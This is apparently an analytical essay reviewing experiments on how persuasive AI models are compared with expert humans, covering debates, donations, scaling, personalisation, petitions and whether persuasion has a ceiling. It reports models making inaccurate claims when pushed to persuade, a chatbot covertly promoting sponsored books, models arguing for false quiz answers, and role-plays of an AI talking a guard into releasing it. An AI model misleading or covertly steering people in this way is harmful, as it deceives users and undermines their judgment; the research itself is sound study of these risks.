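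The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In the three policy experiments, the researchers instructed all of them to persuade by providing information, because that strategy had been the most effective in earlier experiments.

| Persuader | Preparation and incentives | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance, cash prizes | 6.9 |
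| Selected laypeople | Four tournament rounds, cash prizes | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Research, hours of live practice, £1,000 bonuses | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | As above, plus a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructed to persuade with information | about 13.9 |

Replacing an ordinary online worker with a champion debater added 3.6 points, and replacing the debater with an AI system added another 5.6. So the persuader can matter a good deal even when the situation stays the same, and persuasiveness can't be entirely a product of the situation.

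Uneven dropout doesn't explain AI's lead, which remained when the researchers allowed for the most unfavourable pattern of dropout. Between 3.5 and 5 percent of the matched listeners left before giving a final answer, and in the first two experiments fewer left the AI conversations than the human ones.

AI's lead may be smaller when judges rate debating quality. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates, and five people rated each debate. It won 51.2 percent of them and came sixth of 21 on average score. Llama 3.1 is older than most of the models Hackenburg and colleagues used, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they fit the earlier point that winning a debate is different from changing a listener's mind.

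### What coaching added

For the second experiment, 43 of the elite debaters returned and used a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and look through their own earlier transcripts, which showed how much they had persuaded each listener. At any point in a transcript, they could see what the AI would have written in their place.

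The coached debaters had an effect 1.4 points larger than the elite debaters had in the first experiment. The tool may not account for all of this gain, since the debaters had also practised on hundreds of real listeners by then, and those who chose to return may have been the keenest or the best. They remained about 4 points behind the AI, although they had seen exactly how it argued.

### Real money

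In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate some of their £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI's opponents were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, their best-performing model, and instructed it to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points over the control group, or about 21p per listener, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported increases of 17.2 and 6.4 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. In that version, the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from zero to about 13 points. AI increased both the share of listeners who donated and the average amount donors gave.

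Listeners also rated their partners on seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as getting the donor to plan the gift or building up from small commitments. AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. It may have a broad range of persuasive skills, or listeners may have rated everything about the conversation more highly because they enjoyed it. They did find the AI more enjoyable and more empathetic than the canvassers.

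The donation result matters for the talent view's claim that persuasiveness is general. Earlier research had found that an AI system's effect on opinions can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information were worse at getting people to take political action. Here, AI still outperformed the human experts at both changing opinions and raising donations, using a different strategy for each. However, the stakes were very low, and the listeners were donating money they had only just received.

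### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed listeners from the policy experiments. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

On these figures, AI kept about 15 percent of its initial effect and humans about 5 percent. The remaining effects are too small to establish that AI persuades more durably. If the true remaining effect for humans were 1.4 instead of 0.4, they would have kept 19 percent.

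The psychologist Tom Stafford expected something like this when he discussed earlier experiments in *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025). He thought that whatever had led people to their original beliefs would probably sway them again after the conversation. The listener returns to the same friends, newspapers and interests, and the persuader is no longer there. That explanation would favour the situational view, but people may also forget what they read, and the follow-up can't distinguish the two.

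### Were some humans much better than others?

Each group's average doesn't show whether a few members were much more persuasive than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the spread in persuasiveness between individuals was zero among the elite debaters and 0.7 points across all the human groups together.

An estimate of zero doesn't mean that all the debaters were equally persuasive. It means that their results varied no more than one would expect from luck. Each debater held about 18 conversations. If individual listeners scatter by 20 points, as assumed earlier, then the standard error of a debater's average is

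20/√18 ≈ 4.7 points

If the debaters' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of their observed averages would rise only from 4.7 to √(4.7² + 2²), or 5.1. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, or about 55 debaters with 18 conversations each. With that many debaters, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects would still be zero about one time in five. It would be zero more than four times in ten if the true standard deviation were 1 point, and about one time in twenty if it were 3 points.

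So the experiment makes it unlikely that elite debaters differ greatly in persuasiveness, but it can't rule out a moderate spread. Even with a moderate spread of 2 points, only about one debater in 400 would be 5.6 points better than average, which is what it would take to match the AI.

The other groups may have varied more. The paper gives no separate standard deviation for the selected laypeople, but it estimates that 0.09 percent of them would match AI. If their true effects follow a bell curve, someone at that level is about 3.1 standard deviations above the group's average. AI was 6.7 points above that average, so the implied standard deviation is about 6.7/3.1, or 2.1 points. That is three times the pooled figure, so both estimates are probably rough.

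The tournament offers another way to check whether persuasive talent explains the results. The selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than the random ones. In a bell curve, the average member of the top tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations above the overall average. If ordinary people have a spread of 0.7 points, picking the true top tenth would gain

1.75 × 0.7 ≈ 1.2 points

which is only half of what the researchers observed. With a spread of 2.1 points, perfect selection would gain 3.7 points and could explain all of it.

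But no tournament selects perfectly. If organisers picked the top tenth after eight conversations each, the expected gain would be about 0.1 points with a spread of 0.7, and about 1 point with a spread of 2.1. Several rounds would select better, because the survivors are tested again. The selected laypeople also had better pay and four rounds of practice, which probably explain much of the 2.5 points.

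The human results support the talent view less than they appear to in the table, because the better groups had more practice, preparation and money at stake as well as, presumably, more ability. The debaters also all came from the top of one activity, so they may be more alike than people in general.

### AI at human speed

AI also differed from the humans in *throughput*, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. A typical message from an elite debater was about 51 words long and took about 92 seconds, or roughly 33 words a minute. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write at the same length and speed. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the software kept adjusting the target length to make their average match the debaters'.

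With the limits in place, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from about 4 points to zero. This was a randomised comparison of the same models with and without the limits, so it is strong evidence that throughput produced most or all of the lead. It also helps explain why coaching had disappointing results, since a debater who has seen the AI's best reply still has to type his own while the listener waits.

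The limits on the AI affected more than how much information it gave. Listeners rated the slowed AI 11.8 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points each, while their rating of how human-like their partner seemed rose by 7.5 points. The researchers emphasise that the two ratings about information fell the most. Still, a short reply after a minute and a half of waiting may be less persuasive for reasons that have little to do with facts.

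The slowed AI also matched debaters who had researched the issues, practised for hours and studied the AI's methods. The AI had not prepared for the contest in any comparable way, though it had been trained on an enormous amount of text. At equal length and speed, current AI systems seem to be about as persuasive as the best-prepared humans in the study. That is impressive, but far short of the superpower Bostrom described.

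### Do more facts persuade more people?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text works because it contains more facts. They measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect.

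Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, neither AI nor humans were clearly more persuasive. Excluding the slowed AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more. Including it, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive. Both differences could be due to chance.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look that making more claims causes persuasion. A correlation this strong across 13 groups is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the groups differ in many other ways. Champion debaters may make more claims than random laypeople, but they are also better prepared, better paid and more fluent. Any other trait that ranks the groups in roughly the same order, such as clear writing, would also correlate with persuasion.

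Averages also hide most of the variation between conversations, as they did between users in the Twitter study. Within a single conversation, persuasion can even lead to more claims rather than result from them, because a listener who is warming to an argument may stay longer and ask for more details.

Random assignment helps with some of this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, randomly assigned instructions to AI persuaders and examined whether the instructions that produced more claims on average were also more persuasive. But an instruction to use more facts may also change a message's tone and structure.

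The best independent test is *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which used AI to argue against conspiracy theories that its American participants believed. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale when they gave the AI the standard instructions, but by only 3.8 points when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

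When some of the AI persuaders were asked to be as brief as possible, they used about half as many words (588 per conversation instead of 1,226) and made fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2). Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version. A large effect on conspiracy beliefs therefore seems to require evidence and argument, but not a large volume of them.

This counts against the claim-density explanation but doesn't refute it. In the British experiments, having roughly three times as many claims was associated with about 4 extra points. If the relationship followed the same curve here, cutting the claims by a third would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points. This experiment was designed to detect differences of 6 or 7 points, and a loss of 1.5 is just inside its range of uncertainty. People may also respond differently when an AI contradicts something they already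 believe than when it argues for a policy.

The same curve implies that each additional claim adds less persuasion than the last. To gain another 4 points, an AI system that makes 37 claims would have to make more than 110, or about eight a minute in a typical conversation, and few people would read them all.

A persuader can also easily increase claim density by making up facts, so part of the measured effect may come from misleading people rather than from rational persuasion. In the British experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate.

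### A general ability or a fast typist?

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, concluded from the June version of the paper that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans". Clark, a co-founder of the company that makes Claude, added that humans can match the AI if researchers place artificial constraints on it. The two views disagree about whether those constraints are artificial. If writing speed is part of a persuader's ability, slowing the AI handicaps it, and the contest at full speed is the fair one.

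There is a good case for counting throughput as part of an AI system's persuasive ability, because the system brings it to every text conversation. Throughput also depends on knowledge, since someone who types 37 relevant claims in 14 minutes must first know them. Costello and colleagues point out that even a well-informed human knows only a small part of the evidence on all the conspiracy theories that believers might bring up. An AI system has broad knowledge available on every topic. It led on all ten policy issues and on donations, as we would expect if its ability were fairly general.

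On the other reading, the experiment measured how well each side suits text chat. Debaters and canvassers have spent years learning to persuade people with their voices, but here they had to type, which was slower. A debater took 92 seconds to type 51 words, while a person speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would say about 230 in that time. The audience was also paid to pay attention. Long, dense messages would be far less persuasive to someone who reads two lines and closes the window.

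In the simple model's table, all four experiments fall in a single column, because every conversation was in text and between strangers. The experiments varied the issue and the outcome, and AI came out ahead each time, so its advantage is not limited to one topic. But the results add together AI's general persuasiveness and its special advantage in text, and more experiments in the same setting could not separate them. We need other evidence to tell whether AI keeps its advantage in other settings.

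Stafford made a version of the second argument before these results appeared. He thought that AI systems persuade the same way people do, by giving evidence and making arguments, and that the new part is their ability to hold such conversations on a huge scale. The tie at human speed fits that view well, but the full-speed result fits it less well because AI was also more persuasive in each conversation.

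Researchers could help settle how much of AI's advantage comes from information by giving human persuaders a screen of relevant, ready-written facts to paste into the conversation as they wished. If ordinary people then caught up with AI, the advantage would come from having the evidence to hand, and anyone with the same material could have it too. Costello and colleagues suspect that humans with comparable evidence might do about as well, but they didn't test this.

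## Does AI persuasion keep rising with scale and training?

People given a screen of ready-made facts might persuade as well as the AI systems of early 2026, but AI systems keep changing. If persuasiveness is a single ability that grows with general capability, each stronger model should persuade better than the last at every task. This is easier to test with AI than with people, because researchers can give many models the same instructions and test each one on hundreds of listeners.

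### Larger models and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 language models. The 22 open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The sizes of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Most of the nearly 26,000 participants read one AI message before giving their opinion, while the others read a human's message or none.

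A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size, so a model ten times larger gained

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

The fitted line rises by more than 10 points from the smallest model to the largest, so size mattered. But some models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters persuaded about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

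Larger models may be more persuasive largely because they are better at writing readable English, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. The researchers gave each message one point for each of these. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded nobody, and the largest models already scored the full 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion. This explanation is uncertain, because the score could reflect some other quality that larger models have.

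After accounting for model size, persuasiveness varied between models with a standard deviation of only about 1 point, compared with 2.3 points between issues and 3.4 between individual messages. The topic and the particular text therefore mattered more than which model of a given size wrote the message.

### Three curves through the same points

Three kinds of curve could describe these results. Writing x for the size of the model, they are:

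- logarithmic: effect = a + b ln(x)
- power law: effect = a xᵇ, with b between 0 and 1
- saturating: effect = L xᵏ / (c + xᵏ), which approaches a ceiling L

All three curves eventually show diminishing returns as model size increases, but only the saturating one (here, a log-logistic curve) has a ceiling. This matters because developers tend to multiply the size of their models, and on a logarithmic curve every tenfold increase brings the same gain for as long as someone can pay for it.

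In the first version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) settled on the logarithmic curve. For the published version, they fitted several curves to the same data, leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each curve predicted that model's result.

| Curve | What a tenfold increase in size does | Prediction error | Gain from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters |
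|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Adds a fixed number of points | 1.47 | about 5.8 points |
| Power law | Multiplies the result by a fixed factor | 1.51 | up to about 5 points |
| Log-logistic | Adds less and less near the ceiling | 1.40 | 1.25 points |

The prediction errors are almost the same, yet the forecasts differ by a factor of four or more. The logarithmic forecast uses the slope from the main analysis and the other two come from a separate analysis, so its small lead over the power law means little. Other measures of fit favour the log-logistic curve somewhat more clearly, but I wouldn't rely much on a ceiling that depends on choosing between curves with such similar fits.

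### What a 0–100 scale does to the curve

Any persuader's results must eventually level off on a scale that stops at 100. If listeners start at an average of 40, nobody can raise that average by more than 60 points.

Suppose each listener's rating depends on an underlying leaning z, which has no upper limit:

rating = 100 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A rating of 40 corresponds to a z of about −0.4. Suppose the first generation of AI can raise a listener's z by one unit, the second by two, and so on. Listeners who start at 40 would then end at 64, 83, 93 and 97 with successive generations. The gains shrink from 24 points to 19, 10 and 4, even though the persuader improves by the same amount each time. A flattening graph of ratings is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that persuasive ability has stopped growing.

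But the limits of the opinion scale can't explain why the single-message results flattened so early. The researchers chose issues on which average opinion was moderate, and they put the ceiling on persuasion at about 12 points, which leaves much of the scale unused. The shortness of the messages or the readers' resistance must have mattered more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

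### Training and instructions

In that much larger study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The models differed in how much computing power their initial training used and in their *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves.

| Change | Average gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
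| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Persuasion rose slowly with scale, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a model that had already moved listeners from 40 to 52 would need about 30 more tenfold increases to move them to 100. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. That interval includes both no growth and growth at the 1.6-point rate.

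The two versions of GPT-4o are more informative, because the researchers believed they were equal in scale. The March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. By the study's curve, a developer would need more than a hundred times the computing power to gain the same 3.2 points through scale.

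The researchers also tried to train models to persuade. Having them imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. In a second method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and another model, trained on 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The companies' models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

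Each model also received one of eight instructions, and the instruction to give facts and evidence worked best. Telling the model to use deep canvassing, the method that had reduced prejudice in door-to-door conversations in the United States, made it less persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The technique may work less well for an AI in a chat than for a person at the door.

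These gains came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent accurate when researchers told the model to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

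The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of features would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

The results support the talent view's claim that persuasiveness can be increased. They give less support to the idea that it simply comes with general capability, since a much smaller model with the right training matched a larger one.

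### Stronger models since 2025

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 Americans. They measured the share of people who supported a position afterwards, so their percentage points aren't comparable with movements on a 0–100 scale. In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Part of this lead may come from the format, since only the AI treatment was a conversation.

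An earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human campaigners. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made AI substantially more persuasive. This is plausible, but their ranking of models fits it poorly. Grok 4 had scored 50.7 percent on a difficult general exam, according to its developer, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored three months earlier. But on immigration it was the least persuasive of the four models, at 18.8 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the most, at 22.4. In a second experiment in November 2025, which included newer models from three of the companies, Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the least.

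The best instruction also depended on the model. Chen and colleagues reused the information instruction from the British study. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three models did slightly better with it. In the terms of the simple model, this is an interaction between the persuader and the method.

The contest with expert humans gives another rough measure of progress. The AI systems in it had an effect of about 13.9 points, compared with an average of 10.6 for models given the same kind of instruction in the 2025 study. The true improvement could be smaller or larger than this difference, because the issues differed and the earlier average includes weak models. Progress in other fields was much faster over a similar period. Chen and colleagues cite a set of advanced mathematics problems on which the best models went from 1 percent correct in June 2024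 to 41 percent in December 2025.

### Does it help to know the listener?

A capable persuader might gain more by tailoring the argument to the person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by having 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. They gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity and party. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over humans could have been due to chance.

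Salvi and colleagues also originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it, but they withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The estimated advantage was still large, at 49 percent higher odds, but the interval ran from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher.

Other experiments have found little or no gain from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader, but its tailored messages did no better than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found much the same. The most precise estimate is the 0.4 points in the table above. That study tested three methods of personalisation, some of which used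 the listener's own explanation of their views, and none added more than 1 point.

So a few facts about a person do little to make current models more persuasive. A profile may add less in conversation because the persuader already learns some of what matters from the listener's replies. None of these experiments tested an AI system that had interacted with the same person for months, and such a system might learn things that a survey doesn't cover.

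### Changing minds and getting people to act

A general talent for persuasion should affect behaviour as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

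AI could therefore persuade people to act, but the versions that most increased support for the petition didn't tend to win the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three types of conversation. Across these 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could still be around 0.5. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, so its correlation of 0.18 is even less certain.

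Other results make it more likely that opinion change and signing really do differ. Where people said they had learned more, opinions moved more (a correlation of 0.87), but signing did not. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but came last for signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others gained the most signatures, with 23.7 points. The gap between them is modest, though, and because every strategy worked fairly well, signing varied little, which makes any correlation with it harder to detect.

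The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The AI therefore got signatures in large part by prompting people who were already inclined to sign.

Persuasion is easier in shopping, because the customer has come to choose something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers pick an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When an ordinary search page ranked these titles higher, 22.4 percent of people chose one. The share was about the same, at 26.8 percent, with a chatbot that merely showed them first. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, it rose to 61.2 percent.

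The chat format alone can't explain that jump, because the neutral chatbot used the same format. Labelling the sponsored books lowered the figure to 55.5 percent, which was not a significant change. But choosing one unfamiliar novel over another is a much smaller step than changing one's mind about immigration, and participants had asked for a recommendation.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. That fits a ceiling for easy tasks. But only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

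### Arguing for true and false answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, where researchers know which answer is right. They paid people to answer correctly while a partner argued for one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

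| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the truth | Accuracy when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was considerably better at informing people than at misleading them, relative to how far accuracy could move in each direction. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points out of a possible 29.8 (41 percent) and lowered it by 15.1 points out of a possible 70.2 (22 percent). By the same measure, the human persuaders were also better at informing than at misleading.

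DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested later, did significantly better than the humans only when it argued for the wrong answer. At the start of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the humans' advice. Claude's rate then fell by about a point with each of the ten questions, while the humans' rate stayed level. The decline came mostly from questions where Claude argued for a false answer. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed its advice less often afterwards, at 60.5 percent instead of 72.6. Confidently rejecting a human partner's false argument made no clear difference.

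If people learn to distrust a persuader, its effect in a first conversation overstates how much it could persuade them over many conversations. An AI system that argued only for true answers might not lose influence this way.

### Voters and conspiracy believers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found that contextual factors explained much of the variation in results. Elections are one example. In 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments in which AI models argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

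According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Lin and colleagues found shifts of around 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Americans had spent nearly a decade forming opinions of Trump, so their smaller shifts resemble the canvassing results, in which voters moved least when they already knew the choice well. But Lin and colleagues used 12 models across the three elections, and differences between models may explain part of the gap. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which voters in a real campaign might not (Nature Asia, 2025).

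In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen themselves by about 20 percent on average. Two later studies count against one possible explanation, that believers trust a machine more than a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations worked even when people took the AI for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

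An AI's persuasiveness can still depend on what its audience thinks of it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT's corrections of mistaken beliefs about economics were less persuasive when people thought the model was politically biased.

How long the effects last also varies. The fall in conspiracy beliefs had not shrunk after two months. But PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained weeks later, as did 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions after a month. The difference may arise because voters return to a campaign that repeats its case every day, while people who have given up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear new arguments for it. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their models, questions and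 participants.

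## Is there a limit to persuasion in principle?

Experiments can test only persuaders that exist, so they can't directly measure how persuasive a mind far more capable than any human could be. People who argue about such a mind have to reason from how conversations work and how listeners resist persuasion.

Persuasion has a limit in the literal sense, since nobody can convince more than 100 percent of listeners or persuade a newborn baby of a political view. The serious dispute is over how far the limit lies above the best human persuaders. A finite limit may offer little comfort if it is far beyond human ability, as a car's top speed is far beyond a runner's.

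Much of the disagreement comes from people having different levels of persuasion in mind. Five levels cover most of what they mean:

| Level | What the persuader can do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | AI has passed this level in text chats |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a determined acquaintance or a good local salesman | AI does better than this with strangers in text chats, but nobody has compared it with friends and relatives |
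| 3. Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause | A few humans have done it, in favourable circumstances |
| 4. Hypnotic | Go far beyond any human, either by winning over huge numbers of people one at a time or by making individuals act well out of character | None |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make any listener do anything the human body can do | None |

A sceptic who insists that no email could make him burn down his own house and someone who replies that Joseph Smith founded a religion can both be right, because the first is denying level 5 and the second is defending level 3.

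The first route to level 4 depends heavily on reach, since it needs only the ability of a charismatic leader and access to a great many people. The second needs a new kind of power over a single person. Informal role-plays in which someone pretending to be an AI talks a guard into releasing it are weak evidence for either route, because both players know that nothing is at stake.

### Does persuasion have a low skill ceiling?

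Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. Chess has a much higher skill ceiling, and programs kept improving long after they had passed the world champion. Sceptics of superpersuasion argue that high ceilings are rare and are found mostly in formal systems with fixed rules, clear results and little luck. Persuasion depends on moods, rivals and events, and people change how they respond once they notice that someone is trying to influence them.

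Noise does limit results, as a small change to chess shows. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent. If a coin toss decided half of all games, that player's score would fall to

0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70

and even a perfect player couldn't expect more than 75 percent. But the player who scores 70 percent would almost certainly win a match of 100 games. A politician fights only a few elections in a lifetime, while an AI system can hold millions of conversations. Noise therefore protects a single listener better than it protects a whole population.

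Adaptation does little to distinguish persuasion from chess, because chess opponents also adapt, and they are trying to win. A more important difference is that a listener can leave the conversation. She can close the window, ask a friend or take a week to think, and the persuader's skill is useless once she stops paying attention. Whole societies also adapt, as they did to spam, but that takes time, and a very capable persuader might change its methods faster than people learn to recognise them.

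The sceptics' argument works better for long campaigns than for single conversations. The best political forecasters beat other people mainly on questions about the near future. A persuader trying to steer an election two years away would have to foresee how thousands of people and events will interact. In a conversation, it has to anticipate only one person's next few replies, and it finds out within a minute whether it was right.

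There is also an evolutionary argument for a low ceiling. Persuading others has helped people survive and find partners for as long as humans have had language, whereas skill at advanced mathematics has not. Natural selection may therefore have brought humans closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, leaving machines less room to improve on them. But it acted on people who could talk to only a few others at once and forgot most of what they read, and it did not produce anyone who could recall every relevant study or hold a million separate conversations.

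### How much can one conversation carry?

However intelligent a persuader is, it can only use the channel it has. Greater skill can make up for some handicaps, but not all. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight, but a program that started with just its king and pawns would lose to an ordinary club player.

Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a listener who typed nothing could read about 3,400 words in a 14-minute conversation. This is a firm limit on the advantage an AI system gets from writing quickly, because writing faster than the listener can read achieves nothing. The limit is much looser in a long relationship. Someone who chatted with an AI for an hour a day could read more than five million words in a year.

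The listener's replies also carry limited information. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains roughly one bit per letter, so a listener who types 200 words sends about 1,000 bits. This is a loose limit, since 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from eight billion. The bigger difficulty is that most of what she types won't reveal what would change her mind, and she may not know that herself.

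Arbitrary control would require far more, namely words that could produce any response the persuader chose. AI systems have a weakness of this kind, because attackers can make small changes to an input that produce an output of their choosing. They find these changes by calculating how each one affects the network, or by trying thousands of variations. A persuader can't inspect a listener's neurons or restart her after a failed attempt, and words that worked on one brain might do nothing to another. Such words might exist, but these obstacles are a good reason to doubt that anyone could find them through conversation.

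### How do people check what they are told?

Listeners also have defences. Speakers want to affect their listeners, and a false statement may do that as well as a true one. If listeners believed everything they heard, they would be misled so often that they would do better to stop listening. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that communication could survive only because humans evolved ways of checking information, which they call *epistemic vigilance*, along with the ability to share it.

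Listeners check the source by considering whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. They also check the content, for example by considering whether a claim fits with what they already know. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a busy street, where people trust one another not to collide but still watch where others are going.

An experiment published in 1990 by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seems to count against this theory. They taught participants supposed Hopi words with sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", then told them whether each sentence was true. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false sentences as true, as if people believe first and doubt afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers later used statements whose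 falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that people are not strongly gullible. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier went further and argued that people are too hard to influence. That fits the results from canvassing and the Unification Church's workshops, where most people stayed unconvinced.

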